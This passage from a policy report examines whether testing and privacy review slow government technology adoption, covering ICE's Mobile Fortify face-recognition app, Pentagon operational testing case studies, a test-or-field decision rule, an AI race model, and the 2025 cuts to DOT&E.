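Under the threshold analysis, the app required a privacy impact assessment. But privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that existing paperwork was "sufficient", according to a letter to DHS from the privacy group EPIC (2025). That paperwork included an older assessment of a law-enforcement database.

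ICE's position has some basis, because the app searches databases that DHS had already assessed. But the public can learn little from a database assessment about officers who scan faces in the street. According to the threshold analysis, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the images for 15 years, including those of US citizens. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* adds that DHS's own policy called for a full assessment of mobile apps that collect such data.

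It is easier to establish that the AI assessment was missing, because ICE disclosed this in the inventory. The White House budget office had issued guidance telling agencies to complete an assessment before fielding a high-impact use of AI, as Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants* explains. The guidance was already in force when ICE fielded the app, but it gave agencies until April 2026 to document their compliance, which offers ICE a partial defence. ICE does not appear to have published a finished assessment since then.

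According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, WIRED reported that DHS approved the Mobile Fortify app after ending centralized privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. This left more of the decision to privacy officers inside the agencies that wanted the app. A 2023 directive had barred officers from using a face match as the only basis for enforcement.

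None of this proves that the declared emergency caused the missing assessments. Techdirt, a critic of the app, notes that long before Trump's second term, federal agencies were deploying surveillance tools without first finishing the paperwork.

ICE has since made plans to extend the technology to local police, potentially in more than a thousand agencies, according to Cox's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026). ICE's privacy office again accepted the older documents, this time for three years unless the collection or use of personal data changes, as reported in Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

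### Known errors and lawsuits

The clearest public example of an error comes from an Oregon court case. An immigration agent testified that officers photographed a handcuffed woman with Mobile Fortify and then called her by the name it returned. She did not respond, so they took another photograph and got a different name. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that both names were wrong.

The app had been used about 100,000 times by then, according to WIRED, so one documented case is almost no evidence of its error rate. DHS has not published how many matches were wrong. A person released after a mistaken scan may never find out what the app returned.

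Errors are more dangerous if officers trust the result too much. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had told the committee they treated a match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He said officers could then ignore contrary evidence, including a birth certificate.

Police use of other face-recognition systems has led to more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail has sued, alleging that police in North Dakota relied on a match without corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). These cases did not involve Mobile Fortify, but a possible match in that system can also lead to an arrest.

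Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its immigration operations, including its use of biometric scans. In July, three people who had observed immigration officers filed a separate suit, alleging that DHS had illegally recorded them and revoked their membership of trusted-traveller programmes (Raw Story, *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces*, 2026). Court records from Maine show how ICE's records on a person can feed into border screening (Kimery, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on whether Mobile Fortify itself is lawful.

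### Why NIST kept testing

NIST's tests continued through all of this. More than 350 algorithms had entered its one-to-one face test by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier, advertised its results from searches of a list of 12 million people. NIST did pause its face and iris tests at one point, but only to upgrade its system.

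One reason is that NIST's tests don't obstruct companies or agencies. Companies submit their algorithms voluntarily, and a good ranking helps them win customers. NIST runs the tests on its own schedule with photographs it already has. It cannot stop an agency from fielding an app, so an official in a hurry has no reason to oppose the tests.

The agency that wants a system has to write the privacy impact assessment itself, publish details that may embarrass it, and ideally finish before the system is fielded. The law requires these assessments, but outsiders have struggled to enforce the requirement. In 2017 and 2019, a federal appeals court rejected attempts by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) because it had not shown the kind of injury needed to sue.

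### Why laboratory accuracy is not enough

Mobile Fortify's supplier, the Japanese company NEC, has good laboratory results, but they do not establish whether the app is safe to use. In July 2024, NEC's algorithms missed 0.15% of people on the list at a false positive identification rate of 0.001, meaning that one in 1,000 searches for somebody not on the list returned a wrong person, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

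Even a program this accurate can make many mistakes. Suppose officers scan 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are on a watchlist. At NEC's laboratory rates, the program would find about 998 of them. It would also wrongly match about 99 of the other 99,000 people, so roughly 9% of its matches would be wrong. If only 100 of the people scanned were on the watchlist, about half the matches would be wrong.

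Face recognition is likely to be less accurate in the street than in NIST's 2018 tests. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) mainly used a set of 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photographs of 12.3 million people. It also used three smaller sets of less controlled pictures, which give better evidence about street use, but an officer with a phone may be photographing a frightened person who is turning away in the dark.

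The error rates also differ between groups. In a 2019 study of one-to-one matching, NIST found that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. The best algorithms had much smaller differences. The opinion piece *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that Black migrants bear much of the harm from ICE's use of the technology, including during the agency's Minnesota operation in early 2026. But nobody outside DHS has the data to measure the app's errors by race.

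NIST also tests only the matching program. An app can identify the right person and still give an officer wrong information if the immigration record is out of date. The error rate also depends on the match threshold, and DHS has not said publicly what threshold it uses or how its officers should treat a weak match. To measure the error rate in the field, independent testers would need to check a sample of real scans against reliable identity documents.

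## Does review slow adoption, and when does it pay to field first?

In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested trucks that could survive roadside bombs. The first usable force of these trucks was not ready until October 2007. Troops go without a useful system for every month it spends in planning, contracting or review, and some may die as a result.

Early use can also reveal faults that trials miss. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Russian jamming had defeated small drones that American start-ups, including Skydio, supplied to Ukraine. Jamming on that scale is hard to reproduce in the United States because it would disrupt aircraft and phones.

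Reviews designed for warships can also waste time when officials apply them to software. Some security patches, for example, took longer to test than the Pentagon's deadline allowed. The whole system is slow, too. GAO's 12-year average delivery time for major programmes rose in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). Several programmes had not updated their delivery dates, so the true average may be longer.

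All this makes a good case that delay is expensive. It doesn't establish that testing causes much of the delay.

### Do tests make programmes late?

Programme managers had complained for years that testers added cost and time. In response, DOT&E examined 67 major programmes that had fallen well behind schedule or run far over budget, and published the results in its *FY 2011 Annual Report*. In 56 (84%), tests had revealed that the system performed badly. In eight (12%), testers had trouble running the test, for example because a range was unavailable. Only one programme, a battlefield-tracking system, was late solely because of a test, which was delayed a year because the Army had sent the test unit overseas.

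The distinction matters because only some delays would disappear if the Pentagon tested less. If a missile misses its target in a trial and engineers spend a year fixing it, skipping the trial would get the missile to soldiers a year earlier, but with the fault still in it.

DOT&E repeated the exercise with 115 programmes that were at least six months late. According to its *FY 2014 Annual Report*, tests had found faults in 87 of them, and 26 had problems running a test, always alongside another cause of delay. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) explains that the Navy had the most trouble running tests, often because ships or practice targets were unavailable. Testing does cause some delay, but more ships and targets would reduce it without weakening the tests.

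Operational testing was also cheap, averaging 0.65% of total programme cost across 78 programmes in the 2011 review. Managers still feel the expense because it comes late in development, when they have little money left.

DOT&E was judging its own work, so its conclusions need support from elsewhere. The Pentagon's acquisition chief, whose managers were making the complaints, commissioned a separate study. It looked at 40 delayed programmes and found testing-related delays in seven, according to Military Periscope (2011).

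A more serious problem is that DOT&E measured delay against each programme's latest published schedule, so a programme that planned two years of tests and finished them on time would not count as late. The reviews therefore provide good evidence that tests seldom overrun by themselves, but little evidence of how much sooner the Pentagon could field systems if it planned fewer tests. DOT&E's 2014 statistical analysis found no significant link between trouble running tests and longer delays, but it had only 26 cases of such trouble and could easily have missed a modest effect.

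GAO came at the problem from another direction, by asking the military services which programmes had had serious disputes with DOT&E. The services named 42 out of 454, according to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). GAO examined ten of the worst and concluded that DOT&E had valid concerns in every one. Most disputes added little cost or delay, but three were expensive or threatened to be:

- For a new version of the Navy's DDG-51 destroyer, DOT&E wanted to fire missiles at an uncrewed ship carrying the same defences, at an estimated extra cost of $320 million to $470 million.
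- For the F-35 fighter, it wanted better equipment for imitating enemy air defences, which contributed to hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs.
- For the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, it wanted to set off explosions near the ship before its first deployment, which could have delayed that deployment by one to six months.

The services had some fair complaints. Officials told GAO that approval of test plans took too long, and that DOT&E's senior staff sometimes rejected plans that its junior staff had accepted. Faster decisions from DOT&E would have saved time without cutting any tests.

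A late production decision does not always keep equipment from troops. The Reaper drone's decision was more than seven years late, but aircraft deliveries were unaffected, according to DOT&E's 2014 list. The Army kept buying Patriot air-defence missiles without a full-rate production decision after the system failed to meet some key requirements in a 2002 operational test. In Iraq the next year, Patriot units did well against simple Iraqi missiles, as expected from the test, but they shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three allied airmen, according to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018).

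### Mine-resistant trucks

Testing did not cause the 33-month wait for mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs) in Iraq. Marine headquarters downgraded the 2005 request to a regular one and decided that Humvees with extra armour would do (Lamb 2017, *Tell-Tale MRAPS*). Neither the Marines nor the Army started a large MRAP programme until Defense Secretary Robert Gates intervened in 2007. Gates later wrote that not one senior official had supported his crash programme.

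Once buying began, the Pentagon rearranged the tests instead of dropping them. According to *Defense Acquisitions*, Sullivan's 2009 testimony to Congress for GAO, the Marine Corps gave contracts to nine companies and ordered four vehicles from each. In March 2007 testers began exposing the vehicles to blasts and driving them over long distances. One company could not deliver in time and another's vehicles fell short of the minimum requirements, so the Marine Corps ended both contracts.

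The other companies increased production while testers moved on to more powerful threats and longer drives. The Marine Corps ordered thousands of vehicles before the operational test began in October 2007. By May 2008, a month before the test ended, companies had delivered 9,121 vehicles.

Fielding the MRAP trucks before full testing made sense because the early tests covered what mattered most, whether people inside would survive an explosion. The design was also low-risk, since it used proven technology and had few requirements. DOT&E's assessment in *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* found that all six versions gave the required protection, but rated two unsuitable, mainly because they broke down too often. DOT&E accepted that the need was urgent, but noted that the limited early testing left few chances to improve the design before troops used it. The trucks were too big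 and heavy for rough ground and narrow streets, and in 2008 the programme bought 822 of a smaller, lighter model.

The number of lives the MRAPs saved is much less certain. The Pentagon once estimated as many as 40,000. An official later admitted this was too high, and new data put the number in Afghanistan at more than 2,000, according to USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. By then the Pentagon had spent $45 billion on the vehicles.

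In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011) doubted that the trucks were worth the money. They tracked monthly casualties in Army battalions as the battalions' vehicles changed. Replacing light vehicles with medium-armoured ones reduced deaths in infantry units, but replacing medium-armoured vehicles with heavy ones, at about $600,000 each, made little further difference. The paper doesn't name the vehicles because of military secrecy rules, but Lamb identifies the heavy ones as MRAPs.

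Lamb argues that the economists should have looked at wounds as well as deaths. The 2011 paper did examine injuries, though its main results concern deaths. Lamb cites a casualty rate of 6% for troops in MRAPs, against 22% in armoured Humvees. The Congressional Research Service attributes the same figures to Pentagon officials. These rates don't adjust for where units drove each vehicle.

In a later reply to another critic, Rohlfs and Sullivan stressed that they had counted all of a unit's casualties, not casualties per attack. Both sides could therefore be right. A truck might protect people far better in each explosion, but if soldiers took more risks in it or spent less time in even heavier vehicles, the unit's total losses might not fall.

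The economists' data also offer some support for fielding quickly. The heavy vehicles arrived during a relatively safe period, and there was suggestive evidence that they would have been worth the money during heavier fighting. The two-year delay before 2007 may have done more harm than any fault troops later found in the vehicles.

### Missile interceptors in Alaska

In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin deploying interceptors against long-range missiles in 2004. The agency in charge met the date by putting its test bed on alert. In its 2004 report *Missile Defense*, GAO warned that no component due for use by that September had been flight-tested in the form the Pentagon would deploy.

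In a separate report, GAO recommended independent, realistic tests of each batch. The Pentagon answered that it did not have to hold formal operational tests before full-rate production.

The deadline did speed up delivery. In 2006, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* found that the Missile Defense Agency had fielded equipment faster than planned, though it delivered less than promised and spent about $1 billion more than its $6.7 billion goal. Because flight tests were delayed, the agency still could not verify how well the system worked.

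A redesigned interceptor then failed both of its flight tests, but the agency had delivered 12 by the time it stopped deliveries in 2011, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group. The cost of proving the design in flight tests rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, Defense Daily reported, and ten delivered interceptors needed refitting. The center also quotes GAO's finding that building before testing contributed to a delay of six and a half years and about $1.75 billion in extra costs. Starting early probably lost more time than it gained for this interceptor.

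The system later did better. In 2017 an interceptor hit a target that imitated an intercontinental missile, though the agency kept cybersecurity testers away from important parts of the system during the test, as Inside Defense (2018) reported. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020) records a successful test in which the agency fired two interceptors at one target.

North Korea first successfully tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, so the 2004 deadline for fielding interceptors now looks unnecessary. Officials could not have known this in 2002, and an unproven defence might still have made an attacker hesitate. But in 2004 nobody had good evidence that the interceptors could protect a city.

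The agency planned to overlap design and production again for the replacement interceptor, which it aimed to field by 2028. Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024) reports that GAO saw a risk in this plan, while Congress was pressing for an earlier date.

### The F-35

The Pentagon ordered its first production F-35s in 2007, a few months after the first test flight. Planners expected to find most design faults with computer models and to use flight tests mainly to confirm the results. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, called the decision "acquisition malpractice".

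Tests found structural cracks, faulty parts and software that was not ready. In 2013 the Pentagon estimated that refitting aircraft it had already bought would cost about $1.7 billion. That was less than 1% of the programme's total cost, so it does not on its own prove that starting early was a mistake.

The F-35 programme ran late even though building began early. DOT&E's 2014 list shows that the date for the first usable squadron slipped by up to six years. Managers then proposed to end development testing early and move unfinished work into a later upgrade programme. According to POGO's *F-35 Still No Finish Line in Sight*, DOT&E called the plan "not executable due to inadequate test resources".

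The Marine Corps declared its version of the F-35 ready for combat in July 2015 and used it to bomb a target in Afghanistan in September 2018. The formal operational test did not start until December 2018. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, when the United States and its allies already had nearly 1,000 of the aircraft.

The F-35 has since flown many combat missions, and American and allied pilots used it for years before the test finished. But GAO found in 2023 that only about 55% of American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions at a given time. From July 2023, the Pentagon refused new deliveries for a year because software for the latest model was not ready. By then the production line and its customers depended on the design, so cancelling the aircraft was no longer realistic.

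| | MRAP trucks | Missile interceptors | F-35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gained by not waiting | Over 9,000 vehicles delivered before the operational test ended | On alert from 2004, 13 years before the first hit on an intercontinental-range target | In service nearly nine years before approval of full-rate production |
| Faults found late | Breakdowns, poor mobility off-road | A redesigned interceptor failed both flight tests | Cracks, faulty parts, late software |
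| Cost of repair | No reliable total | About $1.75 billion in added costs, by GAO's account | About $1.7 billion for early aircraft, estimated in 2013 |
| Result | Good protection in blasts; number of lives saved disputed | Later tests succeeded; never used against a real attack | Used in combat; often unavailable |

The MRAP programme did best because the trucks used proven technology and testers checked the most important feature within weeks. The F-35 and the interceptors depended on new technology, and manufacturers had built many of them before tests exposed the faults.

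### Drone approvals in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine needed far more drones than its pre-war approval system could handle. The government simplified the rules in 2023, and officials said approvals that had taken many months or even years now took weeks. The defence ministry still had to approve a model before buying it for the army, but volunteers and charities supplied many others directly to units.

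Much of Ukraine's drone testing moved to the front. Pilots told manufacturers, often by text message, which radio frequencies the Russians were jamming, and workshops changed the next batch. The government later began awarding units points for hits confirmed on video, and units could spend those points on equipment. This gave the government a rough measure of which drones worked, although videos of hits provided little information about drones that never reached their targets.

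Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, wrote in 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, but that drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment Ukraine damaged or destroyed. An aircraft that failed so often would never pass a normal operational test, but a drone that costs a few hundred dollars can be worth using if one in four hits a tank.

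Fielding first worked in Ukraine because the drones were cheap, failures became obvious within days, and engineers could fix them in weeks. A country at peace lacks that feedback, since its troops may not meet a capable enemy for years. Even in Ukraine, the case for fielding first is weaker when nobody would notice a fault, such as software misidentifying civilians.

### A rule for deciding

A simple calculation makes these comparisons more precise. It needs five quantities:

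- *p*, the chance that the system has a serious fault;
- *d*, the share of such faults that the test would find in time to fix;
- *L*, the added loss if the fault appears in use instead of in a test;
- *c*, the cost of a month's delay;
- *T*, the number of months that testing adds.

If officials field the system now, the expected added loss is *p* × *L*. If they test first, some faults will still slip through, with an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, and they also pay *c* × *T* for the delay. Testing first is therefore better when

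*p* × *L* > *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + *c* × *T*

which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* × *T*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.3, *d* is 0.6, *L* is $500 million, *c* is $10 million a month and *T* is six months. The left side is $90 million and the right side is $60 million, so officials should test first. If the cost of delay doubles to $20 million a month, the right side rises to $120 million and they should field first. The two sides are equal when delay costs $15 million a month.

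Claims about an adversary are mostly claims about *c*. But *c* depends on how much harm this system would prevent in a month, which can be small even when the threat is enormous. For example, an interceptor that cannot hit a missile prevents almost no harm, even if the enemy is about to launch one.

The other quantities can also change a decision. Even a good test has a low *d* if its results arrive too late to act on, as with DOT&E's report on the Predator. *T* can be much shorter than the test itself if production continues during testing, as it did with the MRAPs. A fixed deadline, such as the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new AI models, limits *T* regardless of the other four values.

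A small trial can justify fielding a system early. If officials give the system to a tenth of its users and can withdraw it quickly, *L* might fall from $500 million to $50 million. The left side is then $9 million, so the trial can start now while the full test continues. What users learn during the trial improves the estimate of *p* before the larger decision.

Wide use, by contrast, strengthens the case for testing. If millions of people rely on one AI model, a single fault can reach all of them, and *L* might rise tenfold to $5 billion. The left side then becomes $900 million. At $10 million a month, that would justify up to 90 months of testing.

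But the cost of delay usually grows with the number of users too, since more people are waiting for something useful. If *c* also rises tenfold, the two sides are $900 million and $600 million, in the same proportion as before. Scale justifies more testing only if the harm grows faster than the benefit. That can happen when an error spreads before anyone notices, or when an enemy finds one weakness and exploits it in every copy.

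The rule has limits. Nobody knows *p* exactly before testing, and officials who want a system are likely to underestimate it. Averages also give too little weight to an irreversible disaster. The people who bear the loss may not be the ones who benefit from speed, as when a weapon's errors harm civilians.

### When rivals hurry each other

The rule also treats the adversary's behaviour as fixed. If each side cuts testing because the other does, both could end up with more dangerous systems and no lasting advantage.

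Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied an extreme version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their mathematical model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

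A team values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead of the next by a margin *m*, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can let the leader win, which is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) on average. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *m* and win, which is worth about *s* − *m*. It will not try to overtake as long as

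*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *m*, or *s* ≤ *m*/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (*m*/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, leaving a 60% chance of disaster. With the same lead, the chance of disaster rises to 80% if enmity rises to 1, and the leader can be completely safe if enmity falls to 0.2.

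Close races and bitter rivalries are dangerous. Extra teams can add to the danger because they tend to narrow the gap between the two best. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities can also add to it, because teams take fewer risks when they do not know how capable they and their rivals are.

The model fits defence procurement badly. It describes a single race for one prize, but armies field new systems continually, and a drone that arrives six months after the enemy's is still useful. The model also treats a disaster as hurting everyone equally, whereas a truck that breaks down or a jammer that fails mostly hurts the army that bought it, so that army has a selfish reason to test.

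The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but the redesigned interceptor would probably have been ready sooner if the agency had tested it before building 12. Finding problems late also wastes money. In its report for 2016, DOT&E cited $58 billion spent over two decades on major programmes that the Pentagon eventually cancelled. Some would have failed anyway, but earlier tests could have ended them more cheaply.

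Finally, the model treats each team as a single decision-maker, but a government contains buyers, testers, lawyers and legislators who want different things. A tester with enough independence can slow a programme even when its leaders would rather take the risk.

The model is more relevant when the danger is shared, for example if automated systems on both sides could misread a crisis and start a war. It also suggests why exaggerating an adversary's progress is harmful. Suppose the leader in the earlier example, with enmity of 0.5, believes its lead is 0.1 when it is 0.2. It will cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster will rise from 60% to 80%, even though it would have won the race without the cut.

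## Which review mechanisms survived the pressure, and why?

The argument for testing a system before using it matters only if someone can insist on the test when officials are in a hurry. Congress successfully insisted on testing twice after September 2001, for a cargo scanner and a passenger-screening system. A court had less effect on airport body scanners. In 2025, two review bodies that Congress had created, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) and a privacy board, lost most of their people.

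### Radiation scanners for cargo

By 2005 many trucks and containers entering the United States passed through radiation monitors. The monitors detected radiation but could not identify its source, so cat litter, ceramic tiles and bananas set off alarms that customs officers had to investigate. DHS feared that terrorists would smuggle in a nuclear weapon or the material for one. It wanted a new scanner, the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal, that could tell bomb material from harmless cargo. In July 2006 it announced contracts worth up to about $1.2 billion with three companies.

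That October, GAO found that DHS had justified the purchase by assuming the scanner would detect highly enriched uranium 95% of the time. In government tests the year before, the three companies' prototypes had identified uranium hidden among harmless radioactive goods only 17% to 53% of the time.

Earlier the same month, Congress had barred full-scale purchases until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the scanner would bring a "significant increase in operational effectiveness". It repeated the condition in later spending laws and added that the Secretary must consult the National Academies before certifying.

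This condition had a weakness, because the head of the department that wanted the scanners would issue the certificate. But outsiders were examining the evidence, so a weak certificate would have been hard to defend. In September 2007 GAO reported that DHS had let the companies practise on almost the same radioactive sources it later used in the formal test, and adjust their machines before that test. Testers had also avoided the heavier masking that would have shown where the scanners failed. Secretary Michael Chertoff did not issue the certificate, and DHS ran more tests in 2008.

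GAO considered the new tests more rigorous, but their results gave the programme little support. The new scanner did better than the old monitors when a smuggler used light shielding, and about the same when the shielding was slightly lighter or heavier. Each new scanner would cost about $822,000 over its life, compared with $308,000 for an old monitor. A National Academies committee reported in 2009 that the tests still had shortcomings and recommended combining them with computer models.

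DHS gave up on using the scanner for the first check of every vehicle in February 2010, after field trials produced too many false alarms. It cancelled the programme in July 2011, after spending more than $280 million. GAO had estimated in 2008 that the full plan would cost about $3.1 billion.

The condition probably saved a lot of money, though nobody can know how many scanners DHS would have bought without it. The field trials might have stopped the programme anyway. Waiting carried fairly little risk, because the old monitors were screening most cargo and stayed in place throughout.

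### Secure Flight

Airlines used to check passengers' names against government watchlists themselves. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of DHS, wanted to take over this work and to estimate how dangerous each passenger was. Its first attempt, CAPPS II, alarmed privacy groups, and DHS dropped it in August 2004 in favour of a narrower system called Secure Flight.

Congress had been attaching conditions to the funding since October 2003. Secure Flight had ten, and TSA could not deploy the system, except as a test, until GAO reported that TSA had met them. For example, TSA had to give wrongly flagged passengers a way to appeal, show that the system would not produce large numbers of false matches, protect the data from hackers, and produce a credible cost estimate.

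When President George W. Bush signed the 2003 law, he argued in a signing statement that an agent of Congress could not constitutionally delay a law's implementation. He wrote that the executive branch would therefore treat the GAO condition as advisory, but TSA still waited for it to be met.

In March 2005 GAO found that TSA had met one of ten conditions, by setting up an internal oversight board. That July GAO reported that a TSA contractor had collected more than 100 million commercial records on people for a test, and that TSA's public privacy notices had not properly disclosed the collection. TSA suspended the programme in February 2006 to rebuild it, after spending well over $100 million on it and its predecessor.

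For the rebuilt system, TSA abandoned commercial data and risk scores and compared only a passenger's name, date of birth and sex with the watchlist. In May 2009 GAO judged that TSA had generally met nine of the ten conditions and conditionally met the tenth, on cost and schedule. TSA took over the matching from airlines during 2009 and 2010.

During the long wait, airlines went on comparing little more than names, and innocent people who shared a name with a suspect kept being stopped. Checking dates of birth clears most of them. Had TSA proposed the simpler system in 2004, passengers might have had that benefit years earlier. TSA took two years to accept that its design was the problem, though the conditions did make the agency fix it.

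### Airport body scanners

On 25 December 2009, a passenger on a flight to Detroit tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear. TSA already had a few dozen scanners that could see through clothing, and it quickly expanded their use as the normal first check at airports. GAO told Congress in March 2010 that it was unclear whether the scanners would have found the bomb.

The privacy group EPIC sued. On 15 July 2011, in *EPIC v. DHS*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that TSA should have given the public notice and a chance to comment before imposing the scanners on travellers. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires both for new rules. The judges rejected EPIC's claim that the scans were unconstitutional searches, partly because a passenger could choose a pat-down instead. They let TSA keep using the scanners, since stopping would have disrupted airport security,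 but told it to act promptly on the ruling.

TSA proposed a rule in March 2013, received more than 5,000 comments and issued its final rule in March 2016. By then the scanners had been standard for about six years.

Congress did more than the court to change the scanners. A February 2012 law required software that showed a generic outline of a person instead of an image of the passenger's body. One supplier could not provide it in time, so TSA removed about 250 of that company's X-ray scanners. The court had considered whether TSA followed the right procedure, and nobody in the case had to prove that the scanners found bombs. In 2015 the press reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

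### The cuts to DOT&E

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E to 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel, with only one member of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career grade. The office's position had looked much stronger because permanent statutes set out its independence and its role before full-rate production.

Hegseth gave speed as one of his reasons, writing in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that some of the office's functions affected "our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter". Staff without a place among the 30 would get layoff notices within seven days and go on leave. All the senior executives went on leave too. Contractor support would end within the same week, and the office would have to wait 60 days before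 asking for any of it back.

The size of the cut depends on the starting figure, but the office lost more than half its people on any of those reported. Press reports at the time counted 94 staff, while CBS News gave 118 civilians. GAO's slides of June 2026 listed 126 authorized civilian positions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), but the breakdown in GAO's appendix adds up to 89. Empty posts may explain some of the gap.

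The office won back some positions, and GAO counted 45 in January 2026. The recovery was uneven:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office also lost a directorate that had handled emerging technologies, policy and strategic initiatives. This could matter for AI, though Military Times does not report who took over the directorate's work.

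### Did the cuts save $300 million?

Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Even if each of the 96 lost positions had cost a generous $250,000 a year, cutting them would have saved only $24 million, so most of the savings had to come from contracts and other test work.

The biggest loss was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that analysed test results for the office and ran its main database. The Pentagon ended all the institute's tasks for DOT&E within about a week. According to GAO, staff then lost access to test data for about two months.

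The budget figures do not match the promised saving. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists spending of $348.7 million on the office's account in 2025. Congress provided $336.1 million for 2026, only $12.6 million less. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $112.4 million. If Congress agreed, the account would be about $236 million smaller than in 2025, still short of the promised $300 million unless the rest came from other accounts.

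### What GAO found in June 2026

GAO concluded that the reorganization had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of the 173 programmes then on its list. Staff who follow individual programmes told GAO they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The office also had less space for secure work, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Military Times reported that electronic warfare was a particular gap.

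Before the cut, the office had roughly three programmes for each civilian position, using GAO's lower starting figure. Afterwards it had almost four (173 programmes and 45 positions), even though the list of programmes was much shorter, and for a time it had no contractors to help.

The list shrank partly for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests and cancelled programmes, but other removals were choices. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* counted only the programmes whose operational tests the office oversaw, and found that their number fell from 251 to 152 between lists dated May and July 2025. The Army's new standard rifle was among those removed. Congress had created the office partly because an earlier rifle, the M16, malfunctioned in Vietnam.

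The office also lost seniority. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to a two-star general, which helped when they had to tell a military service that its test was inadequate. The office filled their roles with less senior staff who also kept their existing jobs. The director told GAO he was working to turn these roles into full supervisory posts.

Oversight was already limited where programmes moved fastest. In 2024 Congress gave DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, $10.6 million to oversee more programmes on the middle tier, the faster buying route for prototypes and proven equipment. By February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 middle-tier programmes.

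The Pentagon justifies these changes by arguing that troops are in more danger from old equipment than from new equipment with some faults. In November 2025 Hegseth said he was accepting more "acquisition risk" to reduce "operational risk", Military Times reported. The military services still run their own tests, and GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some of DOT&E's processes. Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding, but warned that the Pentagon could lose critical independent oversight.

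GAO identified no weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts, but such harm is hard to detect because the people who would have documented the fault have left. The harm could also take years to appear, because many of the weapons now in testing will not see combat soon.

### How Congress responded

Members of both parties questioned the cuts. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said they "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy". His Democratic counterpart, Jack Reed, called them "reckless and damaging". In June 2025 House appropriators asked Hegseth to explain the cuts, citing what they called an increasing need for independent testing (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*).

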